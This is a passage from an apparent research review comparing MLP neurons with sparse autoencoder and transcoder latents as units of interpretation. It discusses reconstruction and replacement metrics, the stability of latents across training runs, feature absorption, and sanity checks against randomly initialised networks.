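Researchers have two ways to judge how well a small set of units stands in for an MLP layer. Reconstruction measures how close the substitute's output is to the layer's real output. The usual score is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is 0 for a perfect copy and 1 for a substitute that always gives the average output. Replacement measures how much the whole model's predictions change when substitutes take the place of its MLP layers. The usual score is the KL divergence, which is 0 when the original and modified models give every next token the same probability and grows as their probabilities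 differ more.

A substitute can do well on one and badly on the other, because later layers don't respond equally to every part of the output. Suppose a layer's output has a component of size 10 that nothing later in the network uses, and a component of size 1 that makes "are" more likely than "is". Squared error treats the components according to their size alone:

| Substitute | Variance unexplained | Probability of "are" |
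|---|---|---|
| Complete output | 0% | 73% |
| Leaves out the small component | 1% | 50% |
| Leaves out the large component | 99% | 73% |

Transcoder training usually minimises squared error, so it favours latents that capture large components of the output, whether or not the network uses them. Keeping only the strongest neurons can instead miss a large component made up of many small contributions. Suppose 50 strong neurons each add a vector of length 1, and 10,000 weak ones each add a vector of length 0.1 in a random direction. The squared lengths come to about 50 for the strong neurons and 100 for the weak ones. Dropping the weak neurons would then leave about two-thirds of the output's squared length unexplained, even if their combined contribution had no effect on the model's predictions.

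Shabalin and Piotrowski found something close to this in several families of models, but only after a correction. Without it, keeping only the strongest neurons in Gemma 3 4B left a fraction of variance unexplained above 1, which is worse than always giving the average output, and changed the model's predictions a lot. The researchers think this is because Gemma 3 rescales each MLP layer's output afterwards, and removing most of the neurons disrupts the rescaling.

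They then trained a linear map for each layer that adjusts the output of the remaining neurons. With the map, the neurons matched the model's predictions more closely than transcoders did, but they still reconstructed the layer's output substantially worse. Adding more trained terms improved the reconstruction but not the predictions. They concluded that part of what transcoders learn is irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

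But the comparison gives the neurons an advantage. The researchers trained the map partly to reduce KL divergence, and the neurons then did better on that measure. They report no similar correction for the transcoders. For Gemma 3 4B, the map has about 6.6 million weights in each layer. It treats every input the same way, so it can't detect new concepts, but it can learn to compensate for the average effect of the missing neurons. A fair test would give the transcoders the same training. The finding that reconstruction improved while predictions stayed the same doesn't depend on this comparison, and it is good evidence that one measure can change without the other.

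Tigges and colleagues did not need this correction for their Qwen model, but they kept 7.8% of its activations. Keeping 64 of 10,240 neurons leaves only 0.6%, so the correction may be needed largely because so few neurons remain.

Transcoders also keep an advantage over neurons in circuits. An attribution graph traces a prediction back through a model's units, with error terms for whatever the units don't capture. Its replacement score is roughly the share of the influence that passes through units instead of error terms. With 10 to 100 active units per token, the range researchers normally use, Gemma Scope transcoders had higher scores than neurons, but transcoders that keep a fixed number of latents per token did not. Arora and colleagues' small circuits for subject–verb agreement show that neurons can be enough for a particular task, but across varied text, the better transcoders still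 explain more with the same number of units.

### Many latents match a neuron

Shabalin and Piotrowski built attribution graphs for the same prompts from neurons and from latents, and the two sets overlapped heavily. Many latents had nearly the same strongest examples, connections and effects on the output as a particular neuron. They called a latent a "neuron feature" if its read and write directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. These latents are a small part of most dictionaries, but on average they are active more than ten times as often as other latents.

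The table gives their share of all active latents in the first and second halves of five models, using the 0.7 threshold.

| Model | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 22% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 42% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24% | 34% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 26% | 14% |

In Gemma 3 4B, the share rises from almost nothing in the earliest layers to over half from the middle onwards. Two-thirds of the way through the model, at the lower threshold, it is 63.8% in Gemma 3 4B and 82.8% in Gemma 3 27B. Qwen 3 1.7B is an exception. The share also depends on the dictionary's training and the threshold.

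Matching latents are active on a subset of the tokens that activate their neurons, about a third as many. They resemble a neuron with its weaker activations removed, which helps explain why latents are easier to describe over their whole activation range.

The matching latents also account for most of a transcoder's agreement with the layer's computation. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the outputs of the transcoder and the layer respond to small changes in the input. In late layers of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two responses was about 0.3. Using only the matching latents gave about the same value, and using only the others gave 0.05. In late layers, the strongest neurons, without any trained correction, matched the layer's responses better than the full transcoder did. Neurons inevitably have some advantage because they are parts of the layer, and the test covers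 only very small changes. But transcoder training could have found other latents that respond as the layer does, and it mostly did not.

Their study of addition in Llama 3.1 8B is more ambiguous. Earlier work had traced much of the calculation to 28 neurons in layer 18, and removing them reduced accuracy from 94.3% to 23.6%. In a transcoder for the same layer, the researchers found 87 latents that write to the same part of the residual stream. Removing all 87 reduced accuracy to 30.6%, almost as much as removing the neurons.

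Of these latents, 63 closely matched one of the neurons and 24 did not. Removing only the 63 reduced accuracy to 75.2%, and removing only the 24 had no noticeable effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski took this as a sign that the 24 are artefacts of training. But removing both sets reduced accuracy by about 45 percentage points more than removing the 63 alone. The 24 latents therefore seem to do part of the calculation, though their contribution is noticeable only when the 63 are missing.

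They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, and counted the latents that appeared in both. With about 32,000 latents per transcoder, 9,800 appeared in both, and 7,600 of those matched a neuron. With a million, only 22,000 appeared in both. That is close to the number of neuron sides in the layer, but fewer than half of these shared latents matched a neuron. In these transcoders, latents that didn't match a neuron also tended to stay near their random starting directions.

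Transcoders that learn a separate activation threshold for each latent, instead of keeping a fixed number of latents per token, gave a different result. Of about 262,000 latents, 67,000 recurred, but only 13,000 in the whole dictionary matched a neuron. Most of the recurring latents were therefore not copies of neurons, and the researchers left them for later work. Their claim that only the matching latents correspond to something stable in the network is too strong for this kind of transcoder.

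Dictionaries are less attractive for mixture-of-experts models, whose layers have many neurons relative to the usual dictionary size. One layer of Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B has 131,584 neurons, and a typical dictionary for a model of that size has about 262,000 latents, or about two per neuron. Even a perfect transcoder of that size could do little more than copy the positive and negative sides of every neuron, and one that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained on such a layer matched only 25.6% of the neurons. They recommend against transcoders with fewer than four latents per neuron, which in practice rules out transcoders for most of these models.

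### Which unit to use at which layer

Most of the tests don't distinguish well between layers. The probes on 113 tasks use the best layer for each task, and the replacement test substitutes for MLP layers throughout the model. Layers matter most for the word pairs, where the researchers tested only the first six layers, and for the comparison of latents with neurons.

In early layers, latents are better for finding specific phrases, and few of them match a neuron. Neurons in those layers seem to work more in groups, as with "social security". In the later layers of most of these models, many active latents are narrower versions of neurons, so neurons provide much of the same information without the need to train a second network. A transcoder is still useful there for separating a neuron's meanings, as with "red", or for building a more compact graph.

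The evidence that neurons reproduce behaviour better is strongest for small changes to the input in late layers, and weaker for whole-model predictions because of the trained correction. It comes from base models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and mostly English text. Shabalin and Piotrowski used only automated measures of interpretability and strong activations on single tokens. They don't rule out that weak activations, or patterns spread over several tokens, are just as interpretable.

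## Do learned directions belong to the network or to the method?

Each training run that produces a dictionary of latents starts from random weights. If the latents are basic units of the network under study, a second run on the same network should find them again. If the network has learned nothing, the method should find little worth describing.

### Training the same autoencoder twice

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia 160M. Both had 32,768 latents and processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, differing only in their random starting weights.

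Latents have no fixed order, so the researchers used an algorithm that pairs each latent in one dictionary with a different latent in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder directions and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. This threshold allows an angle of up to about 46°, which is generous in a space where random directions are nearly perpendicular.

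Only 42% of the latents were shared between runs on the Pythia layer. For Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%. After nine runs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of one dictionary's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight dictionaries.

Some of the latents that failed to recur were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The closest latent in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words. A researcher with only one of these dictionaries would have a plausible list of the network's concepts but couldn't tell which entries depended on the starting weights.

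Overlap was higher for autoencoders trained with the ordinary sparsity penalty than for Top-K autoencoders, and it fell as dictionaries grew. These differences probably explain some more encouraging earlier results. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports training runs that were robust to a change of seed (the number that sets the random choices), and Shi and colleagues cite a test in which 94% of the latents in a dictionary of 3,072 had a close match in a second dictionary.

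In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 Top-K autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a match for each latent. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of them. Roughly half of the latents recurred in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% recurred in at most 5%. Longer training shrank this unstable group, but it still contained about 8% of latents after 10 billion tokens.

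Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable latents did far more damage to the reconstruction and the model's predictions than removing four times as many unstable ones. They chose this ratio because unstable latents are active less often. Unstable latents also tended to respond to surface details such as punctuation, capital letters and fragments of words.

Two dictionaries can have no matching latents and still span the same subspace of activation space. Suppose one dictionary covers a plane with three directions at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another covers it with directions at 60°, 180° and 300°. Each can reconstruct any point in the plane, but the nearest directions from the two dictionaries are 60° apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.5, which would be too low to count as a match. Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of something similar in GPT-2, where the directions of the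 unstable latents from one run spanned much the same subspace as those from another.

This is a good explanation of why some latents fail to recur, but it doesn't identify a basic unit to replace them. The shared subspace had an effective dimension of about 60% of the layer's, which is far too large to represent one concept. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that they have not shown that every unstable latent arises this way.

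### Larger dictionaries do not settle the list

Early work on autoencoders raised the hope that a large enough dictionary would contain the network's true features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents for a layer of GPT-2 small. They call a set of units "canonical" if it is unique and complete and its units cannot be divided further.

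One way to test whether a dictionary is complete is to insert latents from a larger dictionary into it. The reconstruction improves if a latent adds new information, but usually gets worse if the smaller dictionary already has that information, because it is then counted twice. In one such test, a dictionary of 1,536 latents contained 657 that were unlike any in a dictionary of 768, including one for the phrase "make sure". Inserting these latents tended to improve the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary was missing information.

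Besides filling gaps, the larger dictionaries had some latents that seemed to combine several latents from a smaller one. For example, if each input has one of three colours and one of three shapes, six latents are enough, with two active on each input. A dictionary with nine latents can instead have one for each combination, such as "blue square", with only one active on each input. The sparsity penalty favours the nine-latent dictionary, even if the network handles colour and shape separately.

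Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large dictionary. It split the latent for Albert Einstein into directions for science, famous people, space, Germany and words that begin with a capital E, among others. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

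The method is limited because the parts come from another autoencoder, whose size the researchers also chose. This second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and Shi and colleagues note that the test did not involve the network's activations or behaviour. GPT-2 may represent "Einstein" as one thing or several. The study does show that the answer researchers get depends on the size of the dictionary, and Leask and colleagues advise choosing the size that suits the task.

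### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries can split one concept's latent into several, as with base64 in Bricken and colleagues' study. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes two latents in an early layer of Gemma 2 2B, one for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for those that begin with a capital "L". This split does little harm, because both latents are easy to recognise and a researcher can add them together to detect the letter.

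Other splits are harder to interpret. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data that formed two round clouds of points. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two, so the loss can favor many latents even when the data has few features. In GPT-2 small, Makelov and colleagues found a property with two possible values spread over at least ten latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no apparent theme.

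Absorption leaves a latent with unexplained gaps. Chanin and colleagues demonstrated it with a toy model in which one feature is active on 25% of inputs and a second is active on 5%, always together with the first. Think of them as "starts with S" and "is the word *short*". Their directions have length 1 and are at right angles. The autoencoder can represent them in two ways:

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
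|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 is active on | everything that starts with S | everything that starts with S except "short" |
| Latent 2 adds | "short" | "short" and "starts with S" |
| Average sparsity penalty | 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 | 0.20 + 0.05 × 1.41 = 0.27 |

The 1.41 is the length of the combined direction. Both versions rebuild every input perfectly, so training leads to the one with the lower sparsity penalty. This penalty alone is enough to produce the combined direction whenever one feature implies another. Superposition isn't the cause, because each feature has its own dimension.

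Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. One latent seemed to detect tokens that begin with S but did not activate on "short". A separate latent for "short" did activate, and its direction contained a small component of the "starts with S" direction. The "short" latent was about five times as active on this token as the first latent would normally be, so it supplied a similar amount of the S signal. Ablating it badly impaired the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". After the researchers removed the S component from its direction, ablating it had no significant effect.

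Both descriptions are now misleading. The latent labelled "starts with S" misses a word that starts with S, and the latent labelled "short" also carries spelling information. These meanings are more closely related than lipstick and wild boars, but the practical problem is much the same as with a polysemantic neuron, because the label doesn't accurately describe what the unit does. The problem is worse for anyone who wants to use a latent to detect deception or bias, since the behaviour could be present even when the latent is inactive.

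Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model dictionaries they tested. Shi and colleagues report that the average rate reached about 0.35 and rose with dictionary size. However, the measurements cover only first-letter spelling and depend on thresholds set by hand.

### Autoencoders on networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025, revised January 2026), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on those of copies with random weights. In some copies they kept the trained token embeddings, and in others they randomised everything. As a further control, they replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise, so that a word no longer had a consistent representation.

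A language model described 100 latents from each autoencoder and then tried to recognise the tokens on which each latent was active. In the larger models, the scores for random and trained networks were similar. Scores for the noise control were near chance. Standard measures of reconstruction also didn't reliably distinguish trained networks from random ones.

A network with random weights still turns the same word into similar numbers each time, so an autoencoder can find a latent that responds to "lion", and "the word lion" describes that latent accurately. The score measures only whether a description fits the latent, so a latent can score well even if the network has learned nothing.

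Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract things, while in random models the latents stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The overall scores also differed more between trained and random models when the models were smallest, consistent with the difference Bricken and colleagues had found in a one-layer transformer. The failure to distinguish trained from random models is therefore mostly limited to average scores for large models, but many papers report those averages.

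### Latents that barely move

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network but restricted how the autoencoder could train. They worked mainly with a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. In one version, they froze the decoder directions at their random starting values, and in another they froze the encoder instead. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values.

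The headline comparison combines results from more than one type of autoencoder:

| Test | Fully trained | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a named concept with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last test replaces some of the latent activations for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

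The soft-frozen directions could still change substantially, so these scores are less damaging than they look. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that point. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given concept, so a soft-frozen latent can move a long way towards one. The versions with completely fixed parts did worse on several tests. With a fixed decoder, the variance explained fell to 0.58, and the editing score was between 0.57 and 0.62. Even then, the encoder could learn when each latent should be active.

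The fixed decoder nearly matched the trained one at detecting named concepts with one latent, reaching 0.70 at one sparsity level. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the number of latents. With tens of thousands of them, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance, so large dictionaries do well on this test whether or not their directions mean anything.

They also tested autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions. Each activation vector had 100 dimensions and was a sum of about 20 of these directions. When all directions were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions; one of the three found only three. The fourth type, Top-K, recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, as concepts are in real text, Top-K recovered 43% and the other types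 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary contains the right directions, even if the network does represent features as directions.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests and not as a verdict on autoencoders.

### Stricter tests and steadier training

Random networks fail some tests that trained networks pass, which supports the view that learned directions belong to the network. Shi and colleagues describe a study by Karvonen and colleagues, who trained autoencoders on a transformer that had learned from records of chess games and tried to reconstruct the board from the latents. The best autoencoders scored 0.85, compared with 0.01 for a transformer with random weights. The autoencoders had clearly found something the network had learned, though linear probes did better, at 0.98.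 In another test, researchers used latents to control which of two names GPT-2 small uses to complete a sentence, and a decoder fixed at its random starting point did much worse than trained ones.

Recurrence is also a test of whether latents reflect the network. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents collapsed, although the latents' descriptions could still score well. This is probably the best evidence that the stable half of a dictionary reflects the network, but it doesn't support the same conclusion about the other half.

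Another reply is to train autoencoders differently. In Gerasimov and colleagues' tests, only 0.3% of latents were unstable in an autoencoder trained with the ordinary sparsity penalty, compared with 9.8% in a Top-K autoencoder with about as many active latents. But the first autoencoder reconstructed the activations less accurately, explaining 83% of the variance instead of 89%. Gerasimov and colleagues then pooled the latents from many runs, removed near-duplicates, kept those that recurred most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionaries. These were much more stable than the originals and reconstructed the activations almost as well. But a dictionary built from recurring latents is stable by design, so its stability is no longer independent evidence that its directions belong to the network.

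Shi and colleagues report a similar problem with archetypal autoencoders, which tie each latent to patterns in the data. Much of these autoencoders' reported stability came from starting every run at the same point, and the advantage disappeared with independent starts. Matryoshka autoencoders are trained to rebuild the activations from small subsets of their latents as well as from all of them. This builds in a hierarchy from general to specific latents, which reduces absorption but doesn't show that the network uses such a hierarchy.

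The most modest reply is to give up on finding a unique list of directions. Paulo and Belrose already treat a dictionary as a practical way of dividing up activation space, and a latent for faulty code can help someone who is looking for faulty code even if another training run would have divided the space differently. Usefulness still has to be tested against other methods, though. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which probes built on latents did worse on average than ordinary logistic regression, even when examples were scarce or badly labelled. That study used concepts that people had named in advance, so it didn't test how well a dictionary suggests new ones. However useful latents turn out to be, accepting this reply means giving up the claim that they are the network's basic units.

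### The same standards for neurons

Neurons pass the first test trivially. Repeated analyses of the same network find the same neurons because they are part of its architecture. This is not evidence that the neurons mean anything, since a network with the same architecture and random weights has just as many.

Descriptions of neurons can be unreliable. In the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, people found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated a coordinate of the model's output. They also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, and in 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. The coordinates were not MLP neurons, but the same problem applies to them. A theme in a neuron's strongest examples is weak evidence about the neuron unless the same procedure finds no theme where there should be none. Scores for neuron descriptions should therefore be compared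 with scores from a network with random weights, using the same judge and the same kind of text, as Heap and colleagues did for latents. Ye and colleagues found that the neurons of an untrained Gemma model did surprisingly well in probing tests.

A harder test of recurrence is to train the whole network again. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random starting weights. They correlated neurons' activations across the models over 100 million tokens and found that only 1–5% of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs as a neuron in the other models. These "universal" neurons usually had clear interpretations. Bricken and colleagues compared two transformers and found that latents recurred more reliably than neurons.

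When a latent fails to recur in a second autoencoder trained on the same network, the difference must come from the method, because the network hasn't changed. But when a neuron fails to recur in a second network, the first network still computes with it. The second network may have divided the same information differently, for example with one neuron for all vehicles where the first has separate ones for cars and lorries. The low rate at which neurons recur is evidence against the idea that all networks share the same neurons, and so against the hope that a list describing one network's neurons could be reused for the next. It is weaker evidence about whether a neuron is a basic unit of its own network.

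The two tests also overlap, because some recurring latents are close copies of neurons, as Shabalin and Piotrowski found with transcoders. The recurrence of these latents is as much evidence for neurons as basic units as it is for directions.
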